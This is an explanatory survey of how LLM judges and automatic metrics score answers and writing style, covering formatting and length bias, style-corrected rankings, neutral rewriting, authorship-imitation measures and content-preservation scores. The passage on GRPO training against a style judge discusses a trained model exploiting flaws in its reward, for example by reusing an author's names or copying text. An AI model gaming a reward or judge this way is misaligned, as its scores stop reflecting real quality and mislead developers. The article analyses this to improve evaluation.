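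In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked raters to judge answers with deliberate flaws. The raters favored answers with factual errors over those that were too short or ungrammatical. *Style Outweighs Substance*, from 2024, examined judge models, whose preferences many developers were using as evidence that their training methods worked. It found that those preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of a system's quality.

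These studies didn't completely separate presentation from content. A very short answer, for instance, may get a low rating partly because it leaves out facts. Later experiments have used tighter controls.

### Judges without a reference answer

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with the same content. In some pairs, one answer used Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold text and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. In others, one answer was about 2.8 times as long but added only elaboration. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the Markdown or longer answer minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference.

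| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting mattered more than length for every judge except Llama. Any gain in readability explains little of the judges' preference for Markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. All five judges are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

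Preferring one of two equally correct answers is not a factual mistake. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether presentation could make a judge choose a wrong answer. Each pair had a correct answer and one with a planted error, such as an invented fact or a missing condition. They made two altered versions of each pair, one polished and one with only the wrong answer padded to about twice its length. A judge passed each test if it picked the correct answer both before and after the change.

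On 245 difficult pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed both tests 84.7% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B passed the polishing test 73.9% of the time but the padding test only 32.2%. Both tests include the same unaltered pairs, so Llama must have judged at least 73.9% of those correctly, and padding the wrong answer overturned a correct verdict on at least 41.7% of the pairs. The same subtraction gives at least 16.3% for GPT-4o, although it showed no preference for longer answers in Soumik's test. A judge that ignores padding when two answers are equally good may still miss an error surrounded by padding.

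These rates are high partly because the researchers chose pairs that at least one of their seven judges had got wrong. On the full set of 2,092 pairs, most judges scored above 90% on most tests. But padding misled Llama on 41.7% of the 245 chosen pairs, or about 102 pairs, which is at least about 5% of the full set.

Tone can also cost marks. In Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, two judges graded answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. Each answer had a standard version and three altered ones. The instructions told the judges not to penalise grammar, writing style or informal language. Essays still lost marks on the ten-point scale:

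| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

Only one of the twelve tests in mathematics and programming showed a statistically significant penalty, with Qwen deducting 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics. A judge can confirm that x = 4 however casually the student writes it, but can't check an essay this way. The contrast with essays may overstate the effect of style alone, because an informal rewrite can weaken an essay's argument but leaves a correct equation correct.

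Confident and grandiose wording affects which research proposals a judge selects. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 600 research ideas in several styles, including verbose, visionary and overconfident ones. Changing the style replaced 4.6% of the ideas in a judge's top five and 15.9% of those in its top 30. Two people checked 320 of the rewrites and found that 93.1% kept the scientific substance, so changes in content probably explain only part of these changes in ranking.

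Ji and colleagues also gave the judges titles and abstracts of related papers. With papers chosen for each idea, the average effect of style on Llama 3.1 8B's scores fell from 1.35 to 0.17. But the model still gave the stronger idea a higher score in only 11% of test pairs, so its scores had not become much better at measuring quality.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) found a smaller effect from social differences in writing, though it studied decisions on complaints rather than grades. Language models rewrote complaints about US financial companies in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. The styles differed in vocabulary, grammar, formality and politeness. On 1,000 new complaints, the gap between groups in how often a model awarded money was never more than half a percentage point. Individual decisions varied more, with two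 versions of the same complaint getting different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Changing relevant facts had at least 49 times the effect of the largest style gap.

### Judges with a reference answer

Expressions of doubt can sway small judge models even when their input includes the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took answers that people had marked as right or wrong and added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that". The judges received the question, the reference and the altered answer. The table shows how often two of them accepted correct answers written by GPT-4.

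| Judge | No added phrase | Confident phrase | Doubtful phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |

These phrases leave the claims unchanged, and they did not affect human judges' verdicts. The smaller Llama rejected about half of the correct answers, while the larger one lost only three points. Without references, the effect could be large for stronger judges too. When the researchers added phrases expressing doubt to a stronger model's answers, the judges switched their preference to a weaker model's answers in more than 30% of cases.

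More recent judges changed few verdicts in a small test from Zhang's *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 judged whether a reference supported each answer, before and after Zhang added a sentence of filler. On 40 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, the filler changed at most one verdict. On 50 answers to ambiguous questions, where a complete answer has several parts, it changed between one and five, depending on the judge and the prompt. The test was easy because the added sentence included a statement that it was "extra stylistic filler" and should not change the facts.

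The reference may not fully explain this steadiness. On the misconception questions, swapping in another item's reference changed at most 5% of verdicts, which suggests that the judges relied heavily on their own knowledge. Removing the reference lowered accuracy on these questions to between 55% and 75%, but Zhang did not repeat the filler test without a reference.

A direct test would give the same judge plain and restyled versions of the same answers, with and without the reference, and compare how many verdicts changed. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) provides suitable alterations by changing the layout, paraphrasing the text, or making it longer or shorter. It also makes versions that should change the verdict, to catch judges that give everything the same mark.

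### Correcting a ranking for style

Public rankings usually leave the individual verdicts alone and correct for style afterwards. The correction models the chance that answer i beats answer j:

P(i beats j) = σ(βᵢ − βⱼ + γ × zᵢⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here βᵢ is the strength of the model that wrote answer i, zᵢⱼ is the difference between answers i and j in a style feature such as length, and γ is the weight of that feature. A program estimates the strengths and the weight together from many comparisons, then ranks the models by strength alone. If there are several style features, the formula has one weighted term for each.

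Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, applied this in August 2024 to a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. They corrected for length and for the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Their length feature starts from the relative difference:

z = (lengthᵢ − lengthⱼ) / (lengthᵢ + lengthⱼ)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. Suppose γ is 1 and two models are equally strong, but one writes answers three times as long as the other's. Then z is 0.5, and the longer answers should win σ(0.5), or 62%, of the votes. Without the length term, the program would count those extra wins as evidence that the model is stronger.

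The correction changed the ranking. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and the Llama model came third. Length had by far the most influence of the four features. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a style correction for another public ranking.

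AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares each system's answers with those of a baseline, uses a similar method. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the system, the instruction and the difference in length. The corrected win rate estimates how often the system would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. That is good evidence that the corrected win rate better predicts the human votes in Chatbot Arena, but weak evidence that it better reflects factual accuracy, because length and formatting influence human voters too.

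### When a longer answer contains more facts

The correction assumes that a style feature doesn't also measure quality, but length often does. In another of Soumik's tests, the judges compared complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length and preferred the complete answers 88% to 100% of the time. A length feature treats those justified verdicts the same way as a preference for padding.

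A little algebra shows what goes wrong. Suppose that the quantity inside σ really depends on strength, on length and on Fᵢⱼ, the difference in the number of correct facts:

βᵢ − βⱼ + w × Fᵢⱼ + g × zᵢⱼ

If longer answers contain proportionally more facts, so that F = k × z, this becomes

βᵢ − βⱼ + (g + w × k) × zᵢⱼ

The program can estimate only the sum g + wk, which it reports as γ. If g is 0.2 and wk is 0.8, four-fifths of the correction removes credit for facts.

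In the drug trial example, the full reference has 12 words and candidate D, "The trial enrolled 240 patients", has five, so z is 7/17, or 0.41. With γ at 1 and two equally strong models, the formula predicts that the full sentence will win 60% of the time because of its length. The model that wrote it gets no credit for those wins, even though the additional words report the effect on deaths.

Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem. On a reasoning question, for example, a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. Arena warns of a similar problem with its sentiment correction, because a positive tone may go with better answers. A developer who has reference answers could reduce the problem by adding the difference in claim recall to the regression. The length weight would then mostly reflect words that add no matching facts.

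The method also needs each system's answers to vary enough in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a system always writes long answers, the data can't show how its short answers would do. AlpacaEval does not check for this. One remedy is to ask such a system for some shorter answers before estimating the effect of length.

### Rewriting every answer in one style

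Another approach is to rewrite every answer in the same neutral style before grading. This can change the verdict on a single answer, whereas a statistical correction adjusts only a system's average. It also doesn't require deciding in advance which features count as style. However, the rewrite may change the facts in the answer.

Priest tested rewriting on 500 of the complaints, each written in 36 styles. GPT-4o mini rewrote every version in plain, polite, chronological prose, with instructions to preserve each fact and its degree of certainty. The gap between college-educated and high-school styles in GPT-4o mini's own decisions fell from 0.031 to 0.002, on a scale where 0 means no action and 2 means money. The gap between high and low social class fell from 0.024 to 0.003. The decisions still responded to real changes of fact 99% as strongly as before.

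The same rewrites had a different effect on Jev, a model that gives a probability for each remedy. Jev had slightly favoured older and college-educated styles, and after rewriting it favoured younger and high-school styles by almost as much. The neutral text still contained some of the original vocabulary, so rewriting did not remove every clue to the writer's background. These models are sensitive to wording, and a rewrite is itself a new wording. Rewriting did not make decisions clearly more consistent across versions of the same complaint.

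Two other language models compared a sample of the neutral texts with the versions they came from. In 6.5% of cases, at least one flagged a change of fact that could affect the remedy, but both flagged the same text in only 0.2%, so the true rate is uncertain. Even a low rate matters for a factual score. If the rewrite turns "may have cut deaths" into "cut deaths", the candidate loses marks for an overstatement it didn't make. If it changes candidate B's "raised" back to "cut", candidate B gets full marks for a false answer.

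A developer can reduce the errors that rewriting introduces by testing whether the original answer and the rewrite imply each other, and grading the original whenever they don't. Style scores should always come from the original, since the rewrite removes the style they are supposed to measure.

Rewriting also can't help when the judge has misunderstood the content. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student mathematics answers that a judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the reasoning the same. The judge still misgraded 64 of them by at least two points and gave only two the correct mark.

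## What happens when several measures score the same imitation?

Measures of style usually agree that a model imitates someone better after reading samples of their writing, but they differ on which imitation is best and how close it comes to the author. They differ partly because they measure different things and partly because they have flaws, such as rewarding a model for copying.

### Fifty bloggers and four ways to imitate them

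Sawant (2026), in *PERSONALBENCH*, had the language model Qwen 3 imitate 50 people who kept blogs between 1999 and 2004. For each blogger, a model summarised five real posts in neutral language. Qwen then wrote a new post from each summary in four ways, which produced 1,000 posts:

- Unpersonalised: Qwen saw only the summary.
- Few-shot: it also saw five of the blogger's other posts.
- Profile: it read up to ten posts, wrote a description of the blogger's style, and worked from that description alone.
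- Contrastive: it saw samples by the blogger and by three other people whose styles it should avoid, plus figures such as average sentence length.

Sawant scored the results with three kinds of measure. The first used LUAR, the style embedding trained on same-author Reddit posts, to compare five generated posts at a time with five of the blogger's real ones. For the second, a judge model, GLM-4, generated five yes-or-no questions about the blogger's style from ten of their posts, and the trait score is the share of "yes" answers for a generated post. In a separate call, the judge assessed whether one person could have written both the generated post and the real post on the same subject. The third measure was the cosine between two texts' rates of 60 function words.

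A workshop paper from April, Sawant (2026), *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, reports the same experiment with the same figures, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The workshop paper adds the function-word scores for real posts.

| Posts compared with the blogger's writing | LUAR | Traits found | Judged same author | Function words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
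| Unpersonalised | 0.484 | 0.384 | 22% | 0.741 |
| Few-shot | 0.508 | 0.433 | 31% | 0.749 |
| Profile | 0.502 | 0.542 | 29% | 0.761 |
| Contrastive | 0.494 | 0.447 | 36% | 0.752 |
| The blogger's own posts (ceiling) | 0.756 | 0.427 | 30% | 0.742 |
| Other bloggers' posts (floor) | 0.626 | 0.390 | 7% | 0.695 |

LUAR scores every imitation as less like the blogger than a stranger's posts are. Even the unpersonalised posts match the blogger's use of function words about as well as the blogger's own posts do. The judge found more of the blogger's traits in the profile method's posts than in the blogger's own. The measures also rank different methods first, though LUAR's four scores are so close that their margins of error overlap. The unpersonalised posts come last in every column.

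For individual posts, the three measures are almost unrelated. The correlation is 0.013 between LUAR and the trait score, 0.026 between LUAR and function words, and 0.067 between function words and the trait score. Sawant concludes that the measures capture different things. Random error alone probably can't explain correlations this low, because two measures of the same quality would still correlate at 0.2 if each had a reliability of only 0.2.

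The high function-word scores have a simple explanation. Sawant suggests that language models use function words at average rates, whoever they are imitating. An average text can be closer to a person's usual rates than that person's own posts are. Suppose that people's usual rates vary around the general average with variance A, and that one person's posts vary around their own usual rates with variance E. The expected squared distances from the person's usual rates are then

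one of the person's own posts: E

a perfectly average text: A

The average text is closer whenever A is smaller than E, and E is large for short posts. A high function-word score is therefore weak evidence that a model has imitated a particular author.

### Why the judge preferred the profile method

The prompts for the profile method and the judge both told a model to act as a forensic linguist, read one author's samples and describe features such as sentence structure, openings, rhetorical devices and self-reference. Qwen then had to follow every detail of its description, and the judge checked for much the same details. Sawant used models from different companies for writing and judging, but that doesn't remove this overlap.

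The real bloggers' low score supports this explanation. People don't show all their habits in every post, whereas a model with a list of habits can include them all. For example, one blogger's real post was a list of links to entries from a year earlier. The profile method's version opened with "Cheers!!!" and reflected on how time flies, but left out the list.

A more basic fault of the trait score is that it hardly separates a blogger's posts from a stranger's. Bloggers' own posts showed 0.427 of the five traits and other people's posts showed 0.390, a difference of about one-fifth of a trait. That difference is too small for the score to show that an imitation is close to its target.

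The traits also changed between runs. Sawant had the judge list traits three times for each of ten bloggers, then divided the number of traits two lists shared by the number of distinct traits in the pair. The average was 0.22. Two lists of five traits with two in common would score 2/8, or 0.25, so repeated lists typically shared fewer than two. Some of the difference may be wording, since "uses fragments" and "writes incomplete sentences" describe the same habit.

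The judge's same-author verdicts separate bloggers from strangers better, but it accepted only 30% of genuine pairs, compared with 7% of pairs with a stranger's post. Topic may also affect the verdicts, although the judge was told to ignore it. The unpersonalised posts, which Qwen wrote without any information about the blogger's style, passed three times as often as strangers' posts, possibly because they covered the same subject as the real post beside them.

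### When the prompt contains the author's voice

A fair comparison depends on using neutral summaries as writing prompts. When Sawant used the real post's first sentence instead, the judge accepted 50% of the unpersonalised posts as the blogger's work, up from 22%. The first sentence had given Qwen the blogger's vocabulary, punctuation and tone, so these posts were no longer a fair baseline.

The leak would also have led a researcher to conclude that examples of someone's writing make an imitation worse. Adding five sample posts raised the trait score by 0.049 when the prompts used neutral summaries. When the prompts used first sentences, adding the posts lowered the score by 0.080, because the baseline had already risen from 0.384 to 0.587.

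A summary removes the author's wording but keeps the subject. It can also omit details that the model then invents. One blogger's real post quoted a poem by John Henry Newman and named him. The summary used in the profile method mentioned only a poem about reverence and redemption, and the resulting imitation described an anonymous poem found in an old prayer book. The devotional subject matches, but the poem's origin is false, and none of the three measures would detect the error.

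### Does a score below the floor mean that the imitation failed?

A completely failed imitation should resemble the blogger's writing about as much as a stranger's does. An imitation that scores lower must lack something that different bloggers' posts share. Sawant attributes the low scores to the model's own authorial fingerprint, but acknowledges that LUAR wasn't trained on machine text and that the generated posts differ from real ones in format. Qwen was instructed to write two or three paragraphs, while the bloggers wrote whatever they liked.

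A rough formula shows why the score is ambiguous:

LUAR score = b + a − m

Here b is the usual similarity between strangers (0.626), a is the extra similarity from matching the author, and m is a penalty for being machine-written. The few-shot score of 0.508 means that a − m is −0.118. The score would be the same whether the imitation captured nothing of the author (a = 0, m = 0.118) or everything that separates an author from a stranger (a = 0.130, m = 0.248).

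Comparing the same imitations with the wrong bloggers removes most of the problem, because the penalty should apply equally to both comparisons. Sawant's generated posts averaged 0.497 with the right blogger and 0.459 with the wrong ones. The difference of 0.038 is 29% of the 0.130 gap between real authors and strangers. By this calculation, the imitations captured a little of what LUAR uses to identify an author, though some of that is probably topic, since the unpersonalised posts, generated from the subject alone, scored 0.484 with the right blogger.

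Sawant argues that LUAR detects more than machine origin because, among the generated posts alone, it could identify which ones imitated the same blogger, with an AUC of 0.918. The result supports that claim, but LUAR could still score every machine text lower by a similar amount. Posts that imitate one blogger also share that blogger's subjects, and repeating the test on the unpersonalised posts would show how much of the 0.918 comes from topic.

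Another of Sawant's figures suggests that the penalty is large. Measured with LUAR, posts by Qwen and GLM-4, two models from different companies, had an average similarity of 0.753, almost the same as the 0.756 between two sets of posts by one blogger. Both models have 32 billion parameters and ran in a compressed form, so larger models may differ.

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues had 81 people write some texts alone and edit machine drafts of others, such as wedding vows and apology letters, until they sounded right. Editing moved the drafts toward the writer's own style more than toward other participants' styles. But as measured by LUAR, the edited texts were still closer to machine text than to the writer's unaided work. The writers considered the edited texts as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone. A text can therefore get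 a low LUAR score even when its author accepts it as being in their own voice.

The two Sawant papers describe the few-shot method differently, which affects how to read the result. The April paper describes it as having no explicit instruction to imitate, while the August paper prints a prompt that tells Qwen to match the author's sentence structure, tone and punctuation. The August paper's conclusion that stronger instructions wouldn't help depends on Sawant having used the printed prompt.

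### Other authorship tests of imitations

LUAR gave similar results for more capable models. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three Amazon reviews by the same person and asked them to review a different kind of product. From a pool of 2,144 reviewers, they chose the 100 whose reviews were most consistent as measured by LUAR. In the wider pool, similarity averaged 0.80 between two reviews by the same person and 0.63 between two by different people.

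Gemini 3 Pro's imitations averaged 0.70 and Claude Opus 4.5's 0.62. The other four models (Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek 3.2 and two versions of GPT-5.2) scored between 0.51 and 0.57, well below the level for strangers. At the cut-off that best separated real pairs, 32.5% of Gemini's reviews passed as the author's work, compared with 2.5% of Claude's, 1.5% of Grok's and none of the others'. All six models are about a year old, so newer ones may do better.

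Results from other verification methods are mixed. According to Gupta and Ishihara, Zeng and Nini found in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* that GPT-4o's imitations failed to get past established systems under several kinds of prompt. Gupta and Ishihara also report that more strategic attacks with open models succeeded up to 78% of the time in work by Alperin and colleagues (2025).

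Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, found that models nearly always imitated a student's style successfully when given part of the student's essay. They gave five models two paragraphs from an essay, and 91% to 100% of the models' texts passed their verifier. When the models continued the first half of an essay, 97% to 100% passed. When the models had only a statistical profile of the author's style and could choose any topic, at most 7% passed.

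The verifier's design probably explains much of this. Jemama and Kumar built each of its same-author pairs from the first and last 500 words of one essay, so the two passages share a subject as well as an author. One of the verifier's two components is an embedding model trained on meaning, so the verifier could learn to recognise texts from the same essay, which is easier than recognising a person's style. Topic may not explain everything, because 68% to 95% of texts passed when the models were given one paragraph and told to choose a different topic. The paper doesn't report whether the topics they chose were very different.

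The imitations that passed were still more predictable than human writing. Jemama and Kumar measured perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text's words. Human essays averaged 29.5 and the machine texts about 15 to 16, so a text can pass an authorship test and still be easy to identify as machine-written.

### Why attribution and detection give different answers

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, applied four measures to imitations of 400 authors of news stories, emails, Reddit posts and blogs:

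- An attribution model ranked the authors by how likely each was to have written the text, and succeeded if the right one was in the top five.
- A verification model decided whether the imitation and the original text had the same author.
- A stylometric model measured how far the text was from each author's usual counts of features such as word types and punctuation.
- GPTZero, a commercial detector, decided whether a person had written the text.

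The measures mostly agreed on the main question. Giving a model five samples of someone's writing produced better scores than giving it none, except in a few cases where GPTZero classified almost nothing as human either way. Varying the number of samples between two and ten made little difference.

Success depended heavily on genre. The verification model accepted 95% to 97% of the news imitations but only 17% to 21% of the blog imitations. The news result is weak evidence that the models imitated style, because the verification model also accepted 93% to 94% of news texts by models that had seen no samples of the journalist's writing. Those models had only a summary of the original story, so most of the verdicts probably depended on shared content.

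An imitation can also be nearer to the right person than to anyone else on an attribution model's list and still be obviously machine-written. The model picks the nearest authors from that fixed list, so a penalty that applies equally to every author doesn't change its answer. A detector, however, uses the features that separate machine text from all human authors.

The measures disagreed more when Wang, Tripto and colleagues changed how they chose the samples. The table shows averages for three models imitating Reddit users. For the last row, the researchers also gave the models the opening of the real post, then removed that opening before scoring.

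| Samples in the prompt | Verified as same author | Author in top five | Stylometric match | Judged human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 68% | 35% | 72% | 11% |
| Similar length to the target | 70% | 36% | 57% | 52% |
| Similar topic to the target | 53% | 17% | 69% | 13% |
| Five at random, plus the real opening | 73% | 37% | 68% | 22% |

Choosing samples of a similar length made the posts far more likely to pass as human but lowered their stylometric match by 15 points. A developer using only one of these measures would therefore adopt the change if it was GPTZero and reject it if it was stylometry. Including the real opening in the prompt doubled the share of Reddit posts that passed as human, but it lowered both authorship scores in the email and blog tests. An author's own words in a prompt can therefore make the text seem more human without making it more like that author's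 writing.

Genre also affects whether an embedding or a judge is more reliable. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) compared the two on 600 human passages, each with its real continuation and one by GPT-4o. The conversation-controlled style embedding picked the real continuation 82% of the time, and GPT-4o as a judge picked it 68% of the time. In fiction, the judge was right 96% of the time and the embedding 70%. In podcast transcripts, the embedding was right every time and the judge only 33% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Transcripts have the loose structure of speech, and the judge may have picked GPT-4o's continuations because they were tidier.

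### When a good score comes from copying

Gemini's lead over the other models in the Amazon test came largely from reusing the reviewers' sentences. Gupta and Ishihara compared each generated review with the three reviews in its prompt. They found 743 exact sentence matches in the 200 reviews Gemini wrote from a simple prompt, and 690 in the 200 it wrote when told not to copy sentences or phrases. Both counts average more than three copied sentences per review. Gemini also repeated one reviewer's question about why they hadn't thought of a brand before, but replaced the name of a rival product with "the off-brand torture device".

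Some repetition is natural. Gupta and Ishihara compared each reviewer's own texts with one another and found 58 exact matches in all. The other five models had between 1 and 47. Very low overlap may mean that a model has missed the author's favourite phrases, and very high overlap suggests that it has copied whole sentences. The usual overlap between an author's own texts is a sensible target, provided that those texts cover different subjects.

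A high score on an overlap measure such as BLEU can therefore count as success when the reference is a translation, but as a warning when the references are samples of an author's style. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses BLEU in the second way. Its method, EDITORS, trains a model to write like one of 30 literary authors while weakening the parts of the model's internal signals that carry content. It finds those parts by first training on plain restatements of the authors' passages.

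They compared two versions of EDITORS, one of which had an extra early stage of training on the authors' original passages.

| | Style similarity | Content preserved | BLEU with the authors' texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the extra stage | 54.1 | 39.2 | 45.6 |
| Without it | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

In this test, the two versions had nearly equal style scores, but an overlap check showed that the version with the extra stage copied much more, and a separate content score showed that it followed the requested content far less. A developer who looked only at style similarity would have no reason to prefer either version.

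The style score came from six attribution models, which gave different absolute scores but ranked the competing imitation methods in the same order. This agreement is reassuring, but the models are not fully independent. Four of the six used the EDITORS method, and all six were trained on the same authors' books. If a system copies a distinctive passage, all six may detect it and give the output a higher score.

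### Training a model on a style score

The risk of copying and other tricks grows when a style score becomes the training target. Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, trained a story-writing model with 8 billion parameters to imitate Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Thomas Hardy. Their style judge was an embedding model that they had trained to compare passages by the same author and by different authors. The reward for each story was

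reward = 0.6 × style + 0.3 × content + 0.1 × completeness

The content part came from a language model that rated qualities such as coherence and characterisation, and the completeness part checked the length and the ending. The training method, GRPO, has the model being trained write a group of stories for each prompt, 16 in this case. It then makes stories that scored above the group's average reward more likely, and the others less likely.

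This process favours anything that raises the reward, whether or not it improves the style. Suppose that reusing an author's character names raises the style score by 0.2 and lowers the content score by 0.2. The reward rises by 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06, so training reinforces the reuse. A small flaw in a judge might affect only a few texts in an ordinary evaluation, but training makes texts that exploit the flaw more common.

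The trained models averaged 0.893 for style across the four authors, compared with 0.516 for GPT-oss-120B, a much larger model without this training. The same judge supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so the result shows that the models learned to write text that this judge scores highly. Liu and colleagues excluded the target books by Austen and Hardy from the judge's training data, so the judge is less likely to have memorized them. But excluding them doesn't show that the improvement would hold under another measure of style or be apparent to a reader.

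The imitations' high scores are another warning sign. A score of 0 corresponds to the lower quartile for passages by different authors, and 1 to the upper quartile for passages by the same author. Based on the judge's average results on real books, a typical pair of passages by one author would score roughly 0.8. The imitations of Austen averaged 0.984 and those of Twain 0.962, so they matched their targets better than the authors' own books usually match each other. This may simply be because each model imitated a single book, while the real pairs came from different books. But PersonalBench's profile method also outscored the real authors, in that case because of a shared list of traits.

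Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may still reward shared words and subject matter, because it began as a model for comparing meaning. They also warn that training on only 50 plots can encourage repeated structures that earn high rewards, such as similar openings. Scoring the stories with a style measure not used in training would help show whether the gains are real. If the training score keeps rising while the other measure stays flat, or overlap with the author's books increases, the model is probably exploiting the judge.

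## How well do the scores agree with human readers?

Automatic scores agree with human readers most about leakage, which is content carried over from a style sample, and least about style. The measured agreement also depends on which texts are in the test.

### Why similarity scores looked reliable

Researchers usually test a content score on rewrites by existing systems, comparing each rewrite with its original sentence. Similarity scores correlate well with human ratings on this test, although they can't distinguish a change of style from a change of fact. *Mind the Style Gap* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) attributes the high correlations to the test data.

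Human ratings from five older collections show how this can happen. The table gives the correlations of the content ratings with the style and fluency ratings.

| Rewriting task | Style and content | Fluency and content |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler sentences, first collection | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Simpler sentences, second collection | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Formal or informal sentences | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| More appropriate arguments | 0.10 | −0.02 |
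| Positive or negative reviews | −0.34 | No fluency ratings |

In the first collection, a program that only checked whether a sentence read smoothly could reach a correlation of 0.76 with the content ratings without seeing the original. Similarity scores may benefit in much the same way. Pauli and colleagues suspect that successful rewrites by existing systems also tend to stay closer to the original wording than failed ones.

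### Small edits that change the facts

To break this link, Pauli and colleagues built a test set of 500 rewrites, two for each original sentence. One rewrite changes the style a lot and uses freer wording, but keeps the content. The other changes the style less and stays closer to the original wording, but swaps, drops or invents a piece of information.

The researchers wrote 100 of the rewrites by hand, changing the sentiment of news headlines and removing insults from toxic sentences. GPT-4o mini produced the other 400, which make headlines catchier, emails more polite, requests more persuasive and informal sentences more formal. Three people rated each rewrite for style and content on five-point scales.

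One handwritten item uses the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President". The good positive rewrite is "The Great Presidents of China and Brazilian strengthen important ties over lunch." In the faulty rewrite, the Chinese president "enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady". ROUGE-1 gives the good rewrite 0.32 and the faulty one 0.67 without stemming, which would match "President" with "Presidents".

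On this test set, the correlations between common similarity scores and human content ratings were low or negative. The raters agreed well about content, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so noisy ratings can't explain this result. Pauli and colleagues conclude that a content score for rewriting must account for the requested change of style.

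The test set is biased because it deliberately pairs errors with small changes of style. A useless score that rewarded every departure from the original wording would do well on it. Real systems also make large changes that introduce errors and small ones that don't, so a developer would need examples of all four combinations to estimate how a score will behave in use. The negative correlations are good evidence that similarity scores can fail, but not of how often they will fail on a particular system's output.

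### A content score that allows for a change of style

Pauli and colleagues also propose a style-aware score, LogProb, which needs only a small language model. The model reads the original sentence three times, with instructions to rewrite it in the requested style, to paraphrase it and to repeat it. Each time, the program records how probable the model considers each token of the candidate, given the tokens before it. The content score is

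C = (1/n) × Σᵢ log max( pᵢ(restyle), pᵢ(paraphrase), pᵢ(repeat) )

where n is the number of tokens in the candidate. The formula accepts a token if any one of the three instructions makes it likely. In the faulty headline about the presidents, "China" is likely as a repetition and "enjoys" is likely as a more positive wording. "First", which begins the wrong guest's title, should be unlikely under all three.

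Taking the logarithm gives unlikely words a large penalty. If "enjoys" has a probability of 0.2, it contributes −1.6 to the sum, and if "first" has a probability of 0.001, it contributes −6.9. BERTScore has no comparable penalty, because a wrong word usually still has a fairly close match.

A companion formula measures the change of style:

S = (1/n) × Σᵢ [ pᵢ(restyle) − max( pᵢ(paraphrase), pᵢ(repeat) ) ]

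A token raises S when the style instruction makes it more likely than the other two instructions do. For example, "enjoys" would raise S, but "China" would barely change it.

LogProb still averages over tokens, so a near-copy can score well despite an error. Suppose the drug trial reference is the original sentence and the task is to make it chattier. Candidate B copies eleven of its words, each with a probability near 1 because it is a repetition, and changes "cut" to "raised", which has a probability of 0.001. If each word is one token, B scores −6.9/12, or −0.58. Candidate A, the true and chatty version, scores higher only if the geometric mean of its word probabilities is above 0.56. That is hard for a free rewrite, where many different words could come next.

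The score also handles omissions poorly because it sums over only the tokens in the candidate. A missing fact lowers the score only if its absence makes the next word unlikely. Candidate D, which stops after mentioning the 240 patients, might lose very little.

LogProb agreed with human ratings better than a model of similar size prompted to act as a judge did. In an early version of the study, a prompted Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters did better still, so LogProb's main attraction is that it takes little compute.

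### Thirty-two metrics in ten languages

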